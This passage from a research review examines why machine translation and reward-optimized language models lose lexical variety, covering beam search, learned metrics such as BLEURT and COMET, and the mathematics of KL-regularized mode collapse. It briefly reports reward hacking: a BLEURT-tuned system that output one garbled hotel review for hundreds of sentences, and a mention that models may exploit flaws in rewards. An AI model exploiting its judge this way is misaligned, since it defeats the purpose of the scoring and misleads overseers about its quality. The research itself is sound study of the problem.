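Ordinary quality ratings can easily miss this kind of loss. Toral describes an experiment in which raters ranked isolated sentences from Wikipedia articles and preferred the post-edited versions in all three target languages. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that a thousand sentences draw on fewer words, and reward models, which score one output at a time, have the same limitation.

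Toral's figures describe the vocabulary of each collection as a whole, not the similarity between translators. On similarity, he cites Carl and Schaeffer (2017), who compared several professionals' versions of the same text and found less lexical variation when the professionals post-edited than when they translated from scratch.

### Why common words gain ground

A neural translation system trains on sentences paired with human translations, and each training step makes the human translation slightly more probable. Suppose that human translators render "picture" into Spanish as *imagen* 60% of the time, *foto* 30% and *visión* 10%, and that the context doesn't indicate which is right. The training error is lowest when the system's probabilities match those shares, so with enough data the system would learn them and preserve the variety in the human translations.

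The loss occurs when the system writes a translation. Developers usually have it look for the most probable sentence, often with beam search, which extends a few of the most promising partial sentences at each step. The system then chooses *imagen* every time, so the word's share rises from 60% to 100%.

A developer who wants the best match with human translations has good reason to search in this way. A system that always writes *imagen* matches the human translator's word 60% of the time. If it drew words at random according to their probabilities, it would match 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

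Context limits the loss of vocabulary, since *foto* may be the most probable word in a sentence about a photographer. A word disappears only if it is hardly ever the most probable choice, as happens with rare synonyms. Grammatical forms can also disappear when the source text lacks the information needed to choose between them. English "I am intelligent" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but French requires a choice between *intelligent* and *intelligente*. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way point out that a statistical system cannot always distinguish this kind of choice from a choice between synonyms, so it picks the more common form. The decline of *présidente* in the parliamentary translations fits this account.

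The real Spanish data showed much the same pattern as the invented example. Human translators used *imagen*, *imágenes*, *visión*, *foto*, *fotografías* and *fotos* for "picture". Every system used *imagen* even more than the humans did, and the rarest options disappeared.

Training may add to the loss, because a system sees few examples of a rare word and estimates its probability poorly. The 2019 and 2021 studies attribute the narrowing to "algorithmic bias", but their systems used both training and search, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

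### Newer systems and language models

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, compared human translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties with the output of six language models and two older neural NLLB systems. They ran each NLLB system twice, changing only the search method. One run used beam search, and the other drew words at random according to their probabilities.

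They measured literality, their outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1 by combining signals such as how many words line up with the source and how similar the grammar is. A literal French version of "I have other fish to fry" still mentions frying fish. The error scores in the table come from a learned metric and run from 0 (best) to 25.

| Translator | Literality | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.582 | 3.0 |
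| Larger NLLB, beam search | 0.615 | 6.9 |
| Larger NLLB, random draws | 0.583 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.611 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.603 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.594 | 3.3 |

With random draws, the larger NLLB system was about as literal as the humans, so search seems to account for nearly all of its excess literality. In the smaller NLLB system, random draws removed about four fifths of the excess. But random draws also nearly doubled the larger system's error score. Marmonier and colleagues measured literality only on translations with error scores below 5. Fewer random draws met that cutoff, and the sentences that did may have been the easier ones.

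The language models ranged from about as literal as NLLB to nearly as free as the humans. All of them always chose the most probable next word when translating, so these figures include some of the effect of search. The models became less literal when asked to improve their own translations several times. By the fifth version, the Gemma models scored about 0.53, well below the human level. Such models can therefore translate less literally than they do on their first attempt.

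Marmonier and colleagues also tested a version of Olmo 3 Think taken right after supervised fine-tuning. Its translations had a literality score of 0.610, compared with 0.603 for the finished model. So the later training stages did not make its translations more literal, although the difference is small and those stages mostly focused on tasks other than translation.

When the language models edited human drafts, they rewrote 87% to 99% of them. They were slightly more likely to change free renderings than literal ones (a correlation of about −0.1), while human editors were slightly more likely to change literal ones (about +0.03). Both correlations are very weak, and most of the models' edits made the text freer, so this is weak evidence that models make human prose less idiomatic.

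A very free translation can still consist of common words, so literality is not a measure of vocabulary. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* cites work by Kong and Macken (2025) in which classifiers distinguished human translations from those of language models almost perfectly, but the difference they detected need not be a smaller vocabulary.

Fu and Nederhof's experiment with Google Translate shows why. They took about 30,000 news sentences from each of three languages and compared the machine's English with human translations. The machine's lexical diversity, measured by MTLD, was only 3% to 5% lower, yet a classifier based on the language model BERT correctly identified 78% of sentences as human or machine translations. Fu and Nederhof then replaced rare words in both sets until their lexical diversity almost matched, and the classifier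 still got 77% to 78% right. The classifier must have relied mainly on something other than lexical diversity.

*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* also describes research that traces the translationese of language models to their training data. On that account, the models learn translationese from the work of human translators and older machine translation systems, before any judge is involved.

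### What carries over to reward optimization

The translation studies show that a system can favor common words even when it hasn't been trained against a learned judge. To test whether a judge narrowed a chatbot's vocabulary, researchers therefore need to compare the model before and after tuning, using the same decoding method both times. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of search during decoding for the effect of the judge.

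Search also resembles best-of-n selection, since both pick the highest-scoring option. In translation, the score is the system's own probability, so the winner is the option the system rates most likely. A learned judge can give its highest score to something rare. If it scored an unusual metaphor above familiar ones, selection would fill the output with that metaphor. The translation results thus support the idea that picking the maximum narrows output, but they don't show that a judge would narrow it toward the commonplace, since that depends on what the judge has been trained to score highly.

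Chatbots also usually choose their words with some randomness instead of searching for the most probable answer, which weakens the effect that caused most of the vocabulary loss in NLLB. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety because it changes the probabilities themselves. If tuning has raised the probability of the river from 40% to 95%, random draws will produce rivers almost every time.

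A translator has to keep the content of the source, so the choices left are mostly about wording, and counting the different words used captures much of that variation. A request for a metaphor about time leaves the content open too, and word counts miss ideas repeated in different words.

Shrinking vocabulary has an obvious parallel in a chatbot's prose, but interference has no clear counterpart in free writing, because a request for a metaphor contains no sentences to imitate. Interference can also fall while vocabulary shrinks. In Toral's English-to-German subtitles, the neural systems had a lower TTR than the older statistical ones (12.2% below the human translation, against 9.6%), but their grammar showed much less influence from English. On Toral's measure of how German the word order was, the neural systems fell 5.9% short of the human translation, against 31.4% for the statistical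 systems.

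## What happens when translation systems are optimized for learned quality metrics

Machine translation is the clearest test of whether a learned judge narrows language. Developers can tune a translation system to score higher on a learned metric such as COMET. Researchers can then compare the system's wording before and after tuning with a human translation of the same text, which usually exists. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that systems lose rare words even without being tuned on a learned metric, so researchers need to measure whether tuning makes the loss larger.

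### What the metrics score

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation (the reference), so it gives no credit for a good synonym. BLEURT predicts how a person would rate the translation, using the reference but not the source sentence. As Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) explain in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, BLEURT's developers took the language model BERT, trained it on artificial examples to predict several automatic scores, and then trained it on human ratings from WMT, an annual translation competition.

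COMET also uses the source sentence. MetricX is a much larger model that outputs an error score, so lower is better. According to *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024), it was trained on human ratings, translations in which people had marked the errors, and artificial errors. COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE are versions that need no reference translation, so they can score human and machine translations on the same terms.

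*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) points out that COMET was trained on machine translations paired with human ones, and that both contain some translationese. COMET therefore had little exposure to untranslated prose. In tests on English-to-German systems, translationese in the references changed the scores but not the systems' ranking.

### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training comes after a translation system's ordinary training and uses a metric. For each source sentence, the system produces a handful of candidate translations and the metric scores them. The risk is the average cost of the candidates, weighted by how probable the system finds each one:

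Risk = Σ P(y) × cost(y)

Here y is a candidate, P(y) is its share of the candidates' total probability, and the cost falls as the metric's score rises. Training adjusts the system to reduce the risk.

In the earlier example, *imagen*, *foto* and *visión* had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the metric scores them 0.85, 0.84 and 0.70, and risk is the expected value of 1 minus the score, the risk is 0.168. Dropping *visión* and keeping the other two in proportion lowers it to 0.153. This accounts for most of the possible reduction, but to reach the minimum of 0.150 the system must also drop *foto*, even though it scores only 0.01 below *imagen*.

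More recent systems often use reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) rewarded each word separately instead of giving the whole sentence one score. They based the rewards on xCOMET, a relative of COMET that marks errors as minor, major or critical.

### Tuning on BLEURT

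Shu, Yoo and Ha tuned four systems that translate into English, using a simpler method than minimum risk training. The system generated ten candidate translations of a sentence, and training made the one with the best BLEURT score more likely relative to the one with the worst.

| Source language | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
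| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

For Japanese, BLEURT rose by 0.048 and BLEU fell by 8 points. The BLEURT gain is a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores for individual translations (0.48). It looks larger as a percentage (31%) because the starting score was close to zero.

The fall in BLEU could mean that the translations got worse or that they used different words from the reference. Crowd workers who compared the Japanese system's output before and after tuning thought the tuned version conveyed the meaning better in 26% of cases and worse in 29%, with the rest ties. Across three of the languages, the tuned systems left out less of the content but were no more fluent. Shu and colleagues also checked 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25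 better and 5 worse. So the tuned systems seem to have moved away from the reference's wording without a clear loss of quality. However, the workers saw only 50 sentences per comparison in each language and judged the translations mainly against the reference.

These results do not show whether optimization reduces variety. A low BLEU score shows that a system's wording differs from the human translator's, but not that the system uses a smaller vocabulary.

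### One hotel review for 689 sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to optimize translation systems for six language directions against six metrics. The English-to-German system collapsed when trained with BLEURT. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same slightly garbled hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. It translated another 386 as that review with one letter capitalized.

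Yan and colleagues call the review a universal translation, because BLEURT gives it a high score whatever the reference is. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The collapsed system is an extreme case of homogenization across prompts. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of its outputs at 6.58, compared with 11.55 for the human translations, which is equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences instead of about 3,000.

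The system probably converged on a hotel review because its training data contained many of them, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable," which made such text easy to produce. BLEURT also scored this text highly, and Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias.

Tuning the same English-to-German system on COMET caused no collapse. Its COMET score rose by 13%, and its scores on the other learned metrics trained on human ratings rose too. BLEU fell by 15%, and also fell in the other five translation directions. Yan and colleagues suggest that the system was moving toward translations that kept the reference's meaning but not its exact words.

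The hotel review shows that a judge that sees one output at a time can give high scores to outputs that don't vary. The COMET result shows that tuning on a learned judge doesn't always cause such a collapse. BLEURT ignores the source sentence, but that doesn't explain its failure, because a version of another metric, UniTE, also used only the translation and the reference and caused no collapse. BLEURT also caused no collapse in the three translation directions into English. The collapse seems to have required both a particular flaw in the judge and training data that made the flaw easy to exploit.

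The evidence for COMET's better result is limited. Yan and colleagues compared each system when its own metric peaked, which was after 550 training steps for COMET and 5,750 for BLEURT. They also reported entropy only for systems tuned on BLEURT, alone or in combination. Combining BLEURT with COMET, or with the word-matching metric BERTScore, brought the entropy back to 11.55. But that is the maximum for 3,003 sentences, and any system that never repeats a whole sentence reaches it, even with a much smaller vocabulary.

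COMET has also been less stable in later work. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that tuning only on COMET or COMETKiwi made BLEU fall rapidly, as the system wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward prevented this. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) used xCOMET and a language model as judges, found that outputs became repetitive late in training, and added a penalty for repetition. *Mending the Holes* (2026) combines MetricX with checks that the translation covers the source and is in the right language. These safeguards catch broken output, but a system could pass them all and still use a smaller vocabulary across many translations.

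### Literal and machine-made text can score higher

Tuning could also narrow language gradually if the metrics give higher scores to less varied text, and literal translation may be one example. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that no metric can produce a system that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural, except by coincidence. They define accuracy as the average score on a metric that compares a translation with its source or reference. A system is perfectly natural if its translations, taken together, are indistinguishable from text originally written in the target language.

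The argument is that source texts shape the output of even the most accurate system possible, so its overall mix of words and phrases need not match that of text originally written in the target language. Bringing the two closer together then reduces accuracy somewhat. For example, "My teacher is nice" is a natural translation of *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" includes that detail but sounds odd.

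At the 2024 WMT competition, a system that Unbabel had tuned for COMET led on the automatic metrics, but human raters preferred other systems. According to Flamich and colleagues, Unbabel's system did well on accuracy and less well on fluency. This fits their argument, although one competition entry isn't enough to separate the effect of COMET from that of the rest of the system's design.

Under their definition, a system that reused the same few idiomatic phrases would not count as natural, because original writing is more varied. But their experiments could miss such repetition, because they measured naturalness by how predictable the text was, on average, to a language model.

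Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for a similar conflict in English translations of 106 novels. They measured accuracy with COMETKiwi and trained a classifier to recognize original English from its sequences of word classes. Paragraphs with higher COMETKiwi scores looked slightly less like original English, but the correlation was only −0.04. It was −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and close to zero for longer ones. The classifier labeled 28% of human-translated paragraphs as original English, compared with 21% for Google Translate and 15% for the language model TranslateGemma. Since the English originals date from 1800 to 1930, some of the gap between human and machine translations may reflect old-fashioned grammar.

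Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, compared automatic metrics with readers' preferences. They took 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with published English translations and had AI agents draft, review and revise another English version of each novel's opening, about 8,000 words long. Fifteen avid readers took part, with two assigned to each novel. After reading both versions of an opening in full, they preferred the human one in 19 of 30 cases, a result that could be due to chance. At least a day later, they compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words and chose the human one in 522 of 772 comparisons. Every automatic metric gave the AI versions a better average score than the human ones.

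| | Human version | Machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' choices | 522 | 250 |
| COMETKiwi (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 |
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 |

LiTransProQA has a language model answer questions about a translation's literary quality. The agents had used a modified version of it to decide which drafts to revise, so the near-perfect score is unsurprising. That overlap doesn't explain the results for COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE. On individual passages, all the metrics correlated weakly and negatively with the readers' choices, with COMETKiwi's correlation the strongest at −0.32.

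The readers' preference also varied by novel, with the machine version winning from 4% to 88% of the comparisons. Readers could not reliably identify the machine version, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 cases. When asked which version had the more varied or expressive word choice, they picked the human one 18 times and the machine one 10 times, with two ties. This difference could also be due to chance.

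A metric that gives machine text higher scores would narrow language only if that text is less varied and tuning on the metric makes a system's output more like that text. Ferstler and colleagues did not tune any system on these metrics, and their only evidence on variety is the readers' impressions.

### Effects on vocabulary

Few researchers have counted words before and after optimizing for a learned metric. The closest evidence on decoding concerns minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses a metric without retraining the system. The system samples many translations, uses the metric to compare each one with the others, and outputs the one most similar to the rest on average. Jon (2024), in *Thesis proposal*, explains that this puts rare words at a disadvantage because they appear in few of the samples. If six of ten samples use *imagen* and one uses *visión*, the *imagen* versions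 have more near-matches than the *visión* version.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that MBR decoding overused common words, though less than beam search did. Only plain sampling got the word frequencies right, and it gave the worst translations. No one appears to have published a comparable count of word frequencies for MBR with a learned metric such as COMET.

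The 2024 experiment by Lai and colleagues seems to be the only direct measurement of the effects of tuning. They trained a system to translate English books into Dutch, tuned it with different rewards, and tested each version on 31 books. All versions used the same beam search, so decoding can't explain the differences between them.

Lai and colleagues used COMET alone as one reward. Another combined COMET with a naturalness score from a classifier trained to tell human translations from machine ones. A translation earned this combined reward only if it scored at least 0.85 on COMET and the classifier rated it as more likely human than not. In most runs, they also kept training on the human translations at the same time, which served the same purpose as a KL penalty.

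| Dutch translations | TTR | Yule's I | MTLD | MetricX error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.153 | 3.93 | 96.0 | – |
| System before tuning | 0.150 | 3.54 | 90.4 | 2.66 |
| COMET | 0.147 | 3.36 | 90.9 | 2.64 |
| COMET and naturalness | 0.150 | 3.57 | 93.3 | 2.63 |
| COMET and naturalness, without the human translations | 0.121 | 2.27 | 92.4 | 3.06 |

Tuning on COMET alone lowered TTR by 2% and Yule's I by 5%, while MTLD rose slightly. As in the parliamentary translations, lexical diversity fell over the whole text but not over short stretches, which suggests that mostly rare words disappeared. The effect is small and was measured in only one system and one language pair, but it doubled the TTR gap between the system and the human translators.

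Adding the naturalness score returned TTR to its level before tuning and closed about half of the MTLD gap with the human translations. The MetricX error score was slightly better than before tuning, so accuracy didn't suffer. A learned judge can therefore enrich a system's vocabulary if it has been trained to recognize human wording.

The result also depended on continued training on the human translations. Without it, the same combined reward cut TTR by 19% and made the translations less accurate. MTLD stayed above its starting level, so again the loss of variety mostly did not show up over short stretches of text. Longer translations could account for part of the fall in TTR and Yule's I. Lai and colleagues report no run that used COMET alone without the human translations, so the effect on vocabulary of optimizing only for a quality metric remains unmeasured.

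They also compared their method with an earlier one that samples several translations and picks the one a classifier rates most like original Dutch. The earlier method's output had an MTLD of 104.3, higher than the human translations, but its MetricX error score was 4.86. Much of the extra variety may come from random sampling, and some of it may be mistakes. Jon cites a study of English-to-Slovenian translation in which the machine output seemed richer than the human translations until a closer analysis traced much of the difference to errors and inconsistencies.

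Optimizing for a naturalness judge can also reduce lexical diversity. When Lai and colleagues tuned the system only on a classifier that distinguishes original Dutch from human translations, MTLD fell from 90.4 to 26.8, which means the text became highly repetitive. The MetricX error score hardly changed (from 2.66 to 2.75), so a developer who watched only that metric could have missed the problem. Adding COMET to the reward brought MTLD back to 91.0.

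## The view that reward optimization narrows output by its own mathematics

The first explanation for why tuned models sound alike is that the goal of training itself narrows their output, which would happen even if the judge had no bias. The mathematical argument is short, but it is harder to tell how closely real training fits its assumptions.

### Maximizing the score alone

A model's average reward is the sum of each answer's reward times its probability. Moving probability to a higher-scoring answer always raises this average, however small the gap, as with *imagen* and *foto* in minimum risk training. The average reaches its maximum only when every answer below the top score has zero probability. If one answer has the top score, the model must always give that answer, but if several tie, it can give any mix of them.

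Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing reward itself leads to what they call distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer, the best-scoring model would give the same answer every time. They acknowledge that this may be acceptable in tasks such as translation or summarization, where a user often wants only the best output.

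### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers usually add a KL penalty, so the argument has to cover that case too. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the tuned model's probability of answer y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can only move probability from one answer to another. At the maximum, no such move helps, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same amount, c, wherever it goes. Taking the derivative with respect to p(y) gives this condition for every answer:

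r(y) − β ln(p(y) / q(y)) − β = c

Solving for p(y) gives the optimum:

p(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers largely rediscovered. Skobelev and colleagues note that the formula also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum under its own assumptions about preferences.

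Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

p(a) / p(b) = (q(a) / q(b)) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

After tuning, the odds of one answer over another are therefore the reference model's odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward. The table applies this to two metaphors that score 1.0 and 0.9 and were equally likely before tuning.

| β | Factor | Split at the optimum |
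|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73% to 27% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 88% to 12% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% to 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995% to 0.005% |

### A concentrated target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few of the good answers it could give. They argue that even a training algorithm that works perfectly would produce mode collapse, because the optimum is already concentrated. Researchers often treat it instead as a defect of the algorithm.

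GX-Chen and colleagues identify two causes. The first is the exponential factor, which turns a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability when β is small. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β. With that value, the factor for the two metaphors is a 44-digit number, so in effect only one answer is left.

The second cause affects answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. The exponential factor is then 1. If the reference model splits 80% to 20% between two correct answers, the optimum has the same split at any β, so weakening the penalty does not raise the rarer answer's share.

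GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal verifiable rewards, tend to specify a target concentrated on a single high-reward region, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, leads to the same exponential gaps. Reversing the order of the two models in the KL penalty also tends to produce a concentrated target under these settings, although many researchers expected it to preserve more answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards as a remedy.

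The exponential factor supports the view better than the equal-reward case does, because it can create a concentration that was absent before tuning. When answers earn equal rewards, tuning leaves their proportions unchanged, so an 80-to-20 split stays 80 to 20. Tuning therefore fails to restore variety among these good answers, but it doesn't reduce it either.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how reward maximization handles disagreement among raters. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, and the reward model has learned this split exactly, maximizing the reward without a penalty produces a model that always gives the first answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that, on matters of opinion, the model should give the two answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

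In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51-to-49 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely and β is 1, the optimal policy produces them in exactly a 51-to-49 ratio. The ratio becomes about 60 to 40 when β is 0.1 and 98 to 2 when β is 0.01, even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

Even at β = 1, the optimum matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model has no preference between the answers. Suppose the reference model gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare one 10%, while 70% of raters prefer the rare one. Tuning weights each answer's probability by the share of raters who prefer it (0.9 × 0.3 against 0.1 × 0.7), so the tuned model still gives the common answer 79% of the time. As the reference model's preference approaches 100%, the raters' preferences have almost no effect. Xiao and colleagues use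 the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores a minority preference. Neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL penalty with another from the same mathematical family would prevent it.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are so one-sided by drawing two answers per prompt from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually made one answer far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it shrinks rapidly with length, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length caused much of the imbalance. A long version of a common opinion can be far less probable than a short version of a rare one. A large gap in probability between two answers therefore doesn't show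 that the model has stopped expressing the opinion in the less probable one, since that opinion could appear in millions of other texts.

Matching the raters' preferences doesn't guarantee varied output. Xiao and colleagues replaced the standard penalty with one designed to match those preferences. With β at 1, the Llama model's divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but the entropy of its output, which they use to measure diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79.

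### Collapse during training

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how a model changes on the way to the optimum. The model trains on its own answers, so it trains more on those it already writes often. If two answers score equally well but one is more common, the common one gets a larger update each time and becomes even more common.

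Their central equation describes how fast the odds change in an idealized model that chooses among a fixed list of answers:

Rate of change of ln(p(a) / p(b)) = p(a)A(a) − p(b)A(b)

A(a) is the advantage of answer a, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose two good answers both have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 40% and 30%, while a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 30%. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.3, but the first one's lead grows because 0.4 × 0.3 is more than 0.3 × 0.3. When the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the split between the good answers has moved from 57–43 to about 72–28, and when it reaches 0.1%, the split is about 85–15.

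The drift is slow at this point because the bad answer takes about eight times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as it took to fall from 30% to 1%. The good answers' advantage shrinks as the bad one disappears, and the drift would stop if only equally good answers were left. When rewards are equal, collapse depends on the optimization algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable under any algorithm. Their equation assumes ordinary gradient updates. Under natural-gradient updates, which correct for how common each answer already is, two answers with equal rewards would keep their ratio.

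Sinha and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that moved across a grid to one of two endpoints with the same reward. There were 35 routes to one endpoint and 7 to the other. They trained the agent with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each attempt relative to others in a group, and added an entropy bonus. The agent found both endpoints early in training but ended up going to the endpoint with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time.

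They then trained language models on problems with several correct solutions and measured what share of those solutions the models found. GRPO with a KL penalty found 16% in causal reasoning, 32% in three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% in a genetics-inspired logic task. Dividing each reward by how common that solution was raised the figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. The way training rewards common solutions therefore clearly affects how many solutions a model finds. But the comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed from the original model. The rewards also came from automatic checks, not from a learned judge.

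| | GX-Chen and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they analyze | The optimum | The optimum | The path of training |
| KL penalty | Included, often weak | Included, with β at 1 | Absent from the main equation |
| What a varied model would do | Cover all the good answers | Match the raters' proportions | Give answers in proportion to reward |
| Two answers with equal rewards | Keep the reference model's ratio | Keep the reference model's ratio | The commoner one pulls ahead |

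The KL penalty explains the apparent contradiction in the last row. Drifting from the reference ratio increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so training that reached the optimum would have to undo the drift. If there is no penalty, the objective does not correct the drift.

### Whether the optimum is really a collapse

As long as β is above zero and rewards are finite, the exponential factor is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give remains possible at the optimum. This rules out a strict collapse onto one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) relies on a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep its models from collapsing.

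Korbak and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so that tuning resembles a Bayesian update. In their view, the penalty explains how tuned models can keep the original's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues don't dispute the formula, but they disagree about what it implies when β is small.

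A nonzero probability can still be too small to matter. With β at 0.01, the metaphor that scores 0.9 would appear about once in 22,000 answers. Jiang and colleagues collected fifty answers per model, and a sample of that size would have about a 0.2% chance of including the metaphor. Any measure of variety based on a sample of ordinary size would show a collapse.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a further problem in practical training. The penalty acts only on samples the model still produces. Once the model stops producing a certain kind of image, training has no examples to bring it back, even if the optimum includes it.

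*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimum is also the model closest to the reference, in KL divergence, among those that reach a given average reward. The paper takes this as a sign that a model can satisfy the objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. But the same result means that any other model with that average reward would be at least as far from the reference. If the narrowing is severe, it is because the model could not reach that reward without moving far from the reference.

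### Moderate penalties, near-ties and early stopping

Only the gap in reward divided by β matters, so a value of β means little by itself. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. If the gaps between good answers are smaller than β, the optimum stays fairly close to the reference model. If the gaps are ten times β, the lower-scoring answers get almost no probability.

Tuning can also make output more varied. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the judge scores the rare one 0.22 higher. With β at 0.1, the optimum is an even split. Skobelev and colleagues point out that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers, and they offer no evidence that it is more concentrated.

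The amount of narrowing also depends on how many answers score almost as well as the best one. Suppose one metaphor scores 1.0, a thousand others score 0.9, and all start out equally likely. With β at 0.1, the top metaphor's share rises only from 0.1% to 0.27%, because the other thousand together keep nearly all the probability. With β at 0.01, its share rises to 96%. An open-ended request has a very large number of acceptable answers, so a comparison of only two can exaggerate the narrowing under a moderate penalty, though not once β is small enough.

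*SAGE* (2026) lists several other recent methods that, like Olmo 3's, drop the penalty when training on verifiable rewards, often in the hope of increasing variety. These methods can find more distinct solutions, but according to the paper, training often becomes unstable and the model may exploit flaws in the reward. Without the penalty, the reference model no longer limits where training ends up, so the first argument applies and the maximum contains only top-scoring answers.

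In practice, developers stop training long before the maximum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. In the ideal case, stopping at such a limit gives the same model as a larger β. Moving from an even split between two answers to 73–27 takes a KL divergence of 0.11, while moving entirely to one answer takes 0.69, so a limit between these values would leave some of the second answer. Xiao and colleagues reply that early stopping only reduces the bias, because training still moves toward the same target.

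Long training may also narrow output for other reasons. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the target deteriorates over a long run as random variation accumulates. It also cites research that attributes the narrowing to limits on the size of each update or to biases from the model's architecture. If any of these accounts is right, some of the observed narrowing comes from how developers train models rather than from the objective.

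### When a model cannot reach the optimum

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with all invalid answers removed and the valid ones kept in their original proportions, rather than a model that gives a single answer.

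Dymetman argues that collapse happens because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid only if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The tuned model generates each symbol from only the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the third. It can't produce all nine valid sequences in the right proportions without also producing many invalid ones, but it can easily repeat a single symbol, which always gives a valid sequence.

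The tuned model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1. Variety, measured as the effective number of equally common sequences, fell from about 22 at the start to about 1 at the smallest β, compared with about 7 for the filtered model. Another model with the same limitation could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by producing more invalid sequences, each of which the objective penalizes heavily when β is small.

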